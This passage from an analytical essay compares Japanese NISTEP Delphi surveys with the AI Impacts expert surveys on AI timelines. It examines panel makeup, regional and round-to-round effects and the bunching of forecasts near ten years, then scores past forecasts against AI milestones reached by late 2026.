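The two expert panels seem to have fairly similar mixes of employers. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both. In NISTEP's information technology field, 69% worked in academia and 22% in companies or elsewhere.

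The panels' specialisms differ more, since only a quarter to a third of the respondents in NISTEP's field answered any given topic on data science and AI. NISTEP's respondents were also older, with 80% aged 40 or over, while respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey had a median career length of six years.

Differences in seniority and specialism seem unlikely to move the dates much. Seniority and citations did not predict when a respondent in the 2016 survey expected HLMI. Working in a neighbouring field also made little difference. Toby Walsh asked a wider group almost the same question for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). According to Grace and colleagues, Walsh's median dates for a 50% chance were 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts, compared with 2057 among the machine learning researchers in their own survey.

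Region mattered far more. Grace and colleagues grouped the 2016 respondents by where they took their first degree. The table gives the number of years from 2016 to a 50% chance.

| Event | Asia | North America | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 | 44 |
| FAOL | 104 | 169 | 64 |
| AI researcher automated | 109 | 124 | 15 |
| Surgeon automated | 31 | 41 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson automated | 10 | 20 | 10 |
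| Truck driver automated | 10 | 11 | less than 1 |

The data only weakly support the conclusion that a Japanese panel will give earlier dates than an American one. The contrast between Asian and American forecasts comes largely from China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, whose medians for HLMI were 28 and 76 years. Many of the people counted as Asian were working outside Asia. The gap is widest for the most distant and abstract events and almost disappears for truck driving, so it may matter less for NISTEP's AI topics, most of which are specific technologies that respondents expected within about ten years.

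The regional figures are noisy too. The Asian estimate for automating AI researchers is about five years later than the estimate for automating every occupation, so they can't both be right.

By 2023 the regional difference had apparently shrunk. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The earlier gap of 44 years was between Asia and North America alone, so the difference may have shrunk by less than 33 years.

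### Showing experts the group's answers

Unlike NISTEP, AI Impacts does not show its respondents the group's answers, and they seem to have little idea how much they disagree. In 2023, 671 of them estimated how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", although the forecasts varied widely.

Yokoo and Koshiba measured the effect of the second round in the 10th survey, which covered 932 topics in all fields. Between the two rounds, the median date for technological realization moved more than a year later for 22% of topics, typically by two or three years, and more than a year earlier for 6%. The range containing the middle half of the answers narrowed for 41% of topics for technological realization and 57% for social realization.

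Some of this change came from people dropping out, since only 1,933 of the 4,309 first-round respondents returned for the second. On many topics, those who returned had already given later dates in the first round than those who left. Among people who answered both rounds, Yokoo and Koshiba found that the technological date became later for 16% of topics and the range narrowed for 38%. In 2019 about four in five respondents returned, so dropouts should have distorted the published dates less.

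In the 10th survey, respondents kept 85% of their answers on technological dates, moved 11% towards the most common answer and moved about 5% away from it.

These changes plausibly reflect learning. About 60% of respondents' ratings of their own expertise were "low", so many had good reason to take other people's answers seriously. They also revised dates much more often than importance ratings, about 96% of which stayed the same, and revised dates for social realization more often than dates for technological realization. A general wish to agree with the group should have affected the importance ratings as well. Of those who first answered "don't know" about technological realization, 12% switched to "will be realized", as one would expect if they found the group's answer informative.

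One argument that respondents changed their answers to conform is that, between rounds, they learned only how others had voted a month earlier. In an earlier paper on the same survey, *中長期的な科学技術予測における専門家見解の収れん傾向*, Yokoo, Koshiba and Ogasawara (2015) describe the changes as a tendency to follow majority and average opinion. They found that 13.5% of technological dates moved towards the average and only 1.8% moved away from it.

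Following the majority can also hide correct minority views. Yokoo and Koshiba give the example of high-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered in 1986. A few months earlier, some survey respondents had suggested in comments that such a material might come soon, but the combined result did not reflect their view. Partly for this reason, NISTEP based its main analysis of the 10th survey on the first round.

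Answers would move towards the middle under either explanation, so this movement is not evidence for one over the other. Testing whether second-round dates were closer to the truth than first-round dates would help, but neither paper does so. The papers do show a modest effect, a shift of two or three years on about a fifth of topics, which is far too small to explain a gap of several decades between surveys.

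### Why so many dates fall about ten years ahead

*Comparative Analysis of Backcast and Forecast in S&T Foresight 2019* (Yokoo and Kurogi, 2020) explains that NISTEP's panels choose topics they expect to be realized within 30 years. This limits how late the dates can be. If a panel in 2019 believed that full automation of labor was a century away, the topic would not belong on its list. AI Impacts did ask about full automation, and its survey gave a date of 2116. An average of NISTEP's dates will therefore look early compared with a survey that includes the hardest questions.

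The 30-year window does not explain why the dates fall so early in it. In 2019, forecasts for most of the information technology topics peaked in the 2026–2030 band, and none of the published technological dates in the field's summary is later than 2035.

Forecasts bunched even when respondents didn't have to choose from five-year bands. In the 10th survey they could name any single year up to 2050, yet of the 931 topics with a technological date, 245 had a first-round median of exactly 2020 and 362 had a median of exactly 2025. Only 66 had a later median. People evidently prefer round years even when they have a free choice. The five-year bands of 2019 might have added to the bunching, since a respondent may simply tick a box near the top of the list, but they evidently hid the preference for round years more than they created it.

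The second round strengthened the preference, as 259 answers moved to 2025 from 2020 and 186 from 2030. Answers already at 2025 hardly changed.

The distance is similar in both surveys, since 2025 was 11 years away in 2014 and the far end of the most popular band was 11 years away in 2019. Forecast dates should stay the same between surveys if experts are dating fixed events, but move later if experts habitually answer "in about ten years". The topics changed between the surveys, so this comparison can't show which explanation is right. But the forecast for the one closely matched topic from the previous two surveys, the medium for recording personal experience, moved four years later in five years.

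NISTEP's respondents also appear to have exercised real judgement, since they used the later bands when they saw a reason to. They put quantum neural networks, which combine quantum computing and machine learning, in 2035 for the world and 2040 for Japan, much later than image recognition or machine-learning platforms. AI Impacts found similar bunching in 2016 with different experts and a different form of question. Its respondents expected 20 of 32 tasks within ten years, but they too gave much later dates to harder work, such as 2049 for a bestselling book and 2053 for surgery.

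The order of NISTEP's topics is more informative than the exact years. The respondents probably had reasons for placing image recognition before automatic programming and both before quantum neural networks, but a tendency to answer "about ten years" could have shifted all the years.

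## Which of these forecasts have proved accurate so far?

NISTEP has checked its own record since its 1992 survey, when experts looked back at the topics from the 1971 survey. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes the check made for the 9th survey. Twelve expert panels rated each topic from the first five surveys as fully realized, partially realized or not realized. They rated about 70% as fully or partially realized.

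The 70% consists mostly of partial successes. IFENG gives the ratings for each survey about 20 years after it took place:

| Survey | Year of check | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3rd (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 4th (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

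The share of full successes fell from 28% to 10%, but the later lists were also harder, so the forecasters may not have got worse. Respondents expected about 24% of the topics in the first survey to be realized soon, compared with under 2% in the fifth, and Yokoo found that topics with early dates came true more often. The later lists also had more topics about a technology becoming widespread, which IFENG says are difficult to judge and often rated "partly realized".

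A high share of the information technology forecasts were fully realized, while the transport and energy forecasts did poorly. Information technology forecasts often failed because another technology had done the job instead. In 1992, for example, respondents expected an international network of digital telephone lines (ISDN) to cover almost every country by 2004. The panels rated this forecast as not realized because an alternative had appeared.

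NISTEP later commissioned a second check, which IFENG summarizes in its 2022 annual report. It covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the 7th survey, 384 that appeared only in the 6th, and 147 from the 5th that earlier panels had rated as not realized. The share fully or partially realized was again about 70%. Including those 147 topics but not the 5th survey's successes would have lowered the rate by at most seven percentage points.

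### What the realization rate leaves out

Neither figure measures how accurate the forecast dates were. Yokoo did not compare the forecast year with the actual one, because the actual year is often hard to determine. *予測が実現した課題に関する科学技術白書の重要施策の推移* (Kishimoto, Yokoo and Tomizawa, 2015) confirms that the evaluators considered only whether a topic had happened 20 years on. In one of its examples, the 1971 respondents expected a worldwide real-time booking system for transport and hotels by 1980. Evaluators later judged that it existed by 1992, and it would have counted as a success whether it arrived in 1979 or 1991.

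Yokoo reports that 20–30% of the topics that respondents had expected to come true after the check had already done so, at least in part. Thirteen topics from 1992 came true more than five years earlier than forecast, nine of them in medicine and the life sciences.

NISTEP or its contractor chose the experts who judged the forecasts. In the second check, IFENG searched press releases and news articles for evidence, then sent the unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts. People with experience of earlier foresight surveys made the final decision. The procedure is sensible, but people who have helped write such lists may judge the forecasts leniently.

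A topic counts as "partly realized" if some of its contents have come true, or if it has come true from some points of view. IFENG's scheme also puts unclearly defined topics that have happened to some extent in this category, so vague wording can make a topic more likely to count as a success.

For example, respondents to the 1992 survey expected AI that mimics the brain's thought process by 2017. The panels judged it partly realized by the end of 2009, so it counted as one of the thirteen topics realized early. Deep learning became the leading method in image recognition only three years later, and it is hard to think of a system from 2009 that fits the description.

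### AI topics that came back

Topics that reappear in later surveys with later dates are better evidence about timing. The clearest example is preventing the spread of cancer cells, which respondents placed roughly 15 to 20 years away for more than thirty years. In 1977, they expected techniques for this by 1993. Two fields then dated the topic separately, and their forecasts moved to 1999 and 2003 in the next survey, then to 2002 and 2005, and then to 2007 and 2011. Respondents to the 9th survey expected a drug by 2023 and its general use by 2032.

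Several AI topics also recurred, although 岸本 and 富澤 list their importance scores without forecast dates. A workstation that could stand in for a secretary appeared in the 1987 survey, covering the years to 2015, and in the 1992 survey, covering the years to 2020. In 2019, respondents expected AI to take over secretarial work by 2027 in the laboratory and by 2030 in Japanese society. If the earlier panels expected the workstation within the years their surveys covered, the 2019 forecast suggests that the 1987 panel was at least 12 years too early and the 1992 panel at least seven. However, the 2019 topic may be more demanding, since it includes carrying out budgets and writing proposals.

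NISTEP's Delphi surveys included a chip that understands emotion in 1997, 2001 and 2005. Its reappearance suggests that the panels considered it unfinished, but doesn't show how far its forecast date moved. Its importance score fell from 64 to 59 and then 49, and it did not appear after 2005.

In 1992, respondents expected better verification methods to make large, error-free programs quick to develop by 2009. The panels rated this as not realized, for technical reasons. The closest topic in 2019, automatic programming with automatic debugging and verification, was forecast for 2029, two decades later than the original date.

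### NISTEP's 2019 dates, seen from late 2026

The 2019 AI topics seem to have gone the other way. Any score at this stage is lopsided, however, because a topic dated 2028 can already have arrived early but can't yet be late. Only four of the 20 AI topics listed at the beginning had a technological date of 2026 or before, so counting early arrivals now may exaggerate how much the respondents underestimated the pace of progress.

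The table gives a verdict for the topics where one is possible or where the reason for withholding one is instructive.

| Topic | Technological date (world) | Verdict | Social date (Japan) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning platforms for beginners | 2024 | Reached | 2025 | Reached |
| Standard environments for AI software | 2024 | Unclear: popular tools, no single standard | 2027 | Unclear |
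| Information from natural images | 2025 | Early | 2028 | Early |
| Information from free-form text and conversation | 2026 | Early | 2029 | Early |
| Natural-seeming text, images and sound | 2027 | Early | 2029 | Early |
| Secretarial work | 2027 | Largely reached | 2030 | Partly reached |
| Natural dialogue | 2028 | Early | 2030 | Early |
| Human-level speech recognition and speaker identification | 2028 | Transcription early, identification unclear | 2030 | Unclear |
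| Automatic programming and one-stop module search | 2029 | No single verdict | 2032 | No single verdict |
| 30% of working-age people not working | 2032 | Not due | 2036 | Not due |

The forecast for natural dialogue is the largest clear miss. 岸本 and 富澤 write that ChatGPT conversed so naturally on its release in late 2022 that users felt they were talking to a person, and that it spread remarkably fast from the start of 2023. By their account, the technology arrived about five years earlier than forecast, and its use in Japan about seven years earlier.

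Yokoo gives an earlier example of respondents missing a breakthrough. Just before scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, respondents had forecast that livestock would be cloned from a body cell in 2015.

Respondents expected a delay between a technology working in the laboratory and its use in Japanese society. For chatbots there was almost no delay, because anyone in Japan with an internet connection could use ChatGPT as soon as it came out. The same products soon handled images and documents, so those technologies also reached society earlier than forecast. The expected delay may prove more accurate for technologies that need new laws or new machines.

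Forecasts about robots have not come true as early. Another topic in NISTEP's 2019 list describes unmanned factories, shops, warehouses and home deliveries, made possible by the widespread use of robots across several industries. The forecast dates are 2026 for the technology and 2029 for its general use. Examples of each exist, which may be enough to meet the first date, but general use is still some way off.

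Automatic programming can't be given a single score because only some of its conditions have been met. AI agents now write, debug and test software, and often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so this part arrived well before 2029. The topic doesn't specify how large the leap in productivity must be. Programmers have large online collections of open-source modules, but no single collection holds everything. NISTEP's panel evidently considered the module search unfinished, since 岸本 and 富澤 list it again in the 12th survey, where its importance score rose from 78 to 82. Under the rules of the earlier checks, the whole topic would already count as "partly realized" and raise the success rate.

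### The AI Impacts milestones

The milestones in the AI Impacts surveys are easier to score because most describe one task and how well AI must do it. The 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance of machine translation as good as an amateur's by 2024, and systems had reached that level by then. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays, so this milestone came about three years early.

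The forecast for mathematics was much further off. The same respondents' median estimate was that AI would take about 34 years, until 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025, about 25 years before that date, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90.

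Respondents expected a robot to fold clothes as well and as quickly as a shop worker by about 2022, but this has taken longer. In late 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could empty a dryer and fold the contents, but it was still much slower than a person. The forecasts for a bestselling book and surgery are for mid-century, so for now they can only be scored as met early or still open.

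AI has also reached some milestones from the 2023 survey. Respondents expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028 or earlier, and coding agents can now do this. The published date is only an upper limit, so the size of the forecast's error is unknown.

### Forecasters with a score

The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts from its 2022 tournament in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across all topics, but both underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

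One of the four questions was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, and in July 2025 two companies' models reached gold-medal standard. A single surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The forecasts missed in the same direction on all four questions, which is stronger evidence, but the results are not independent, because faster AI progress than expected could have caused all of them.

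Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts and finds a similar pattern. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The errors varied greatly in size. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, which was a decent forecast for such a fast-growing business. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more optimistic about AI than most, forecast that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

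In these results, AI experts did better than superforecasters, who usually have the advantage. Superforecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before and resist exciting stories, which works well when the world changes slowly. AI experts better judged the pace of progress on the benchmarks, but their forecasts were still not good.

### From near milestones to human-level AI

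Older predictions of human-level AI, by contrast, have a reputation for being too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Most commonly, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

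Katja Grace later found that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong accepted the correction. The tendency to predict human-level AI in 15 to 25 years does not depend on that comparison, but it may reflect who makes public predictions. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to write an article about it, whereas a survey also reaches people who would never have published a prediction.

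The AI Impacts surveys give some support to this objection. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey, well outside Armstrong and Sotala's range, to 24 years in 2023. Although 24 years is within the suspicious range, the wait would have stayed constant if respondents had habitually answered "in about twenty years".

It is tempting to correct the HLMI date for the errors on nearer milestones. Suppose that the 45-year wait forecast in 2016 was wrong by the same proportion as one of the tasks:

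| Task | Expected wait | Actual wait | HLMI date after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 10 years | 7 years | Late 2040s |
| Putnam competition | 34 years | 9 years | 2028 |
| Folding laundry | 6 years | At least 8 years | 2076 or later |

The corrected dates are almost half a century apart, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of task. AI Impacts' definition makes the problem worse. Because HLMI covers every task, it arrives with the slowest one:

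T<sub>HLMI</sub> = max(T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>n</sub>)

Here T<sub>i</sub> is the year when machines can do task i to the required standard. If they reach that standard 25 years early in mathematics and on time in the slowest physical task, the date for HLMI doesn't change.

Errors in the near-term forecasts are still some evidence about the longer-term ones, because both may have the same cause, for example if forecasters generally underestimate how quickly money and computing power produce results. AI that is good at mathematics and programming may also speed up research on the slower tasks, including robotics. The researchers seem to have reasoned similarly, since their HLMI date moved sharply earlier after ChatGPT's release.

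Forecasters' track records are of only limited help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with their views on the long-term risk to humanity. Estimating that risk is different from predicting when HLMI will arrive, but both depend on similar judgements about how AI will develop.

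Most of the milestones that AI reached earlier than forecast involve language, programming or mathematics. These skills make up much of what artificial general intelligence requires under definitions that exclude physical work, such as the one the Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses. The panel's median forecast of 2050 is therefore more likely to be too late than a forecast for machines that must also do physical work.
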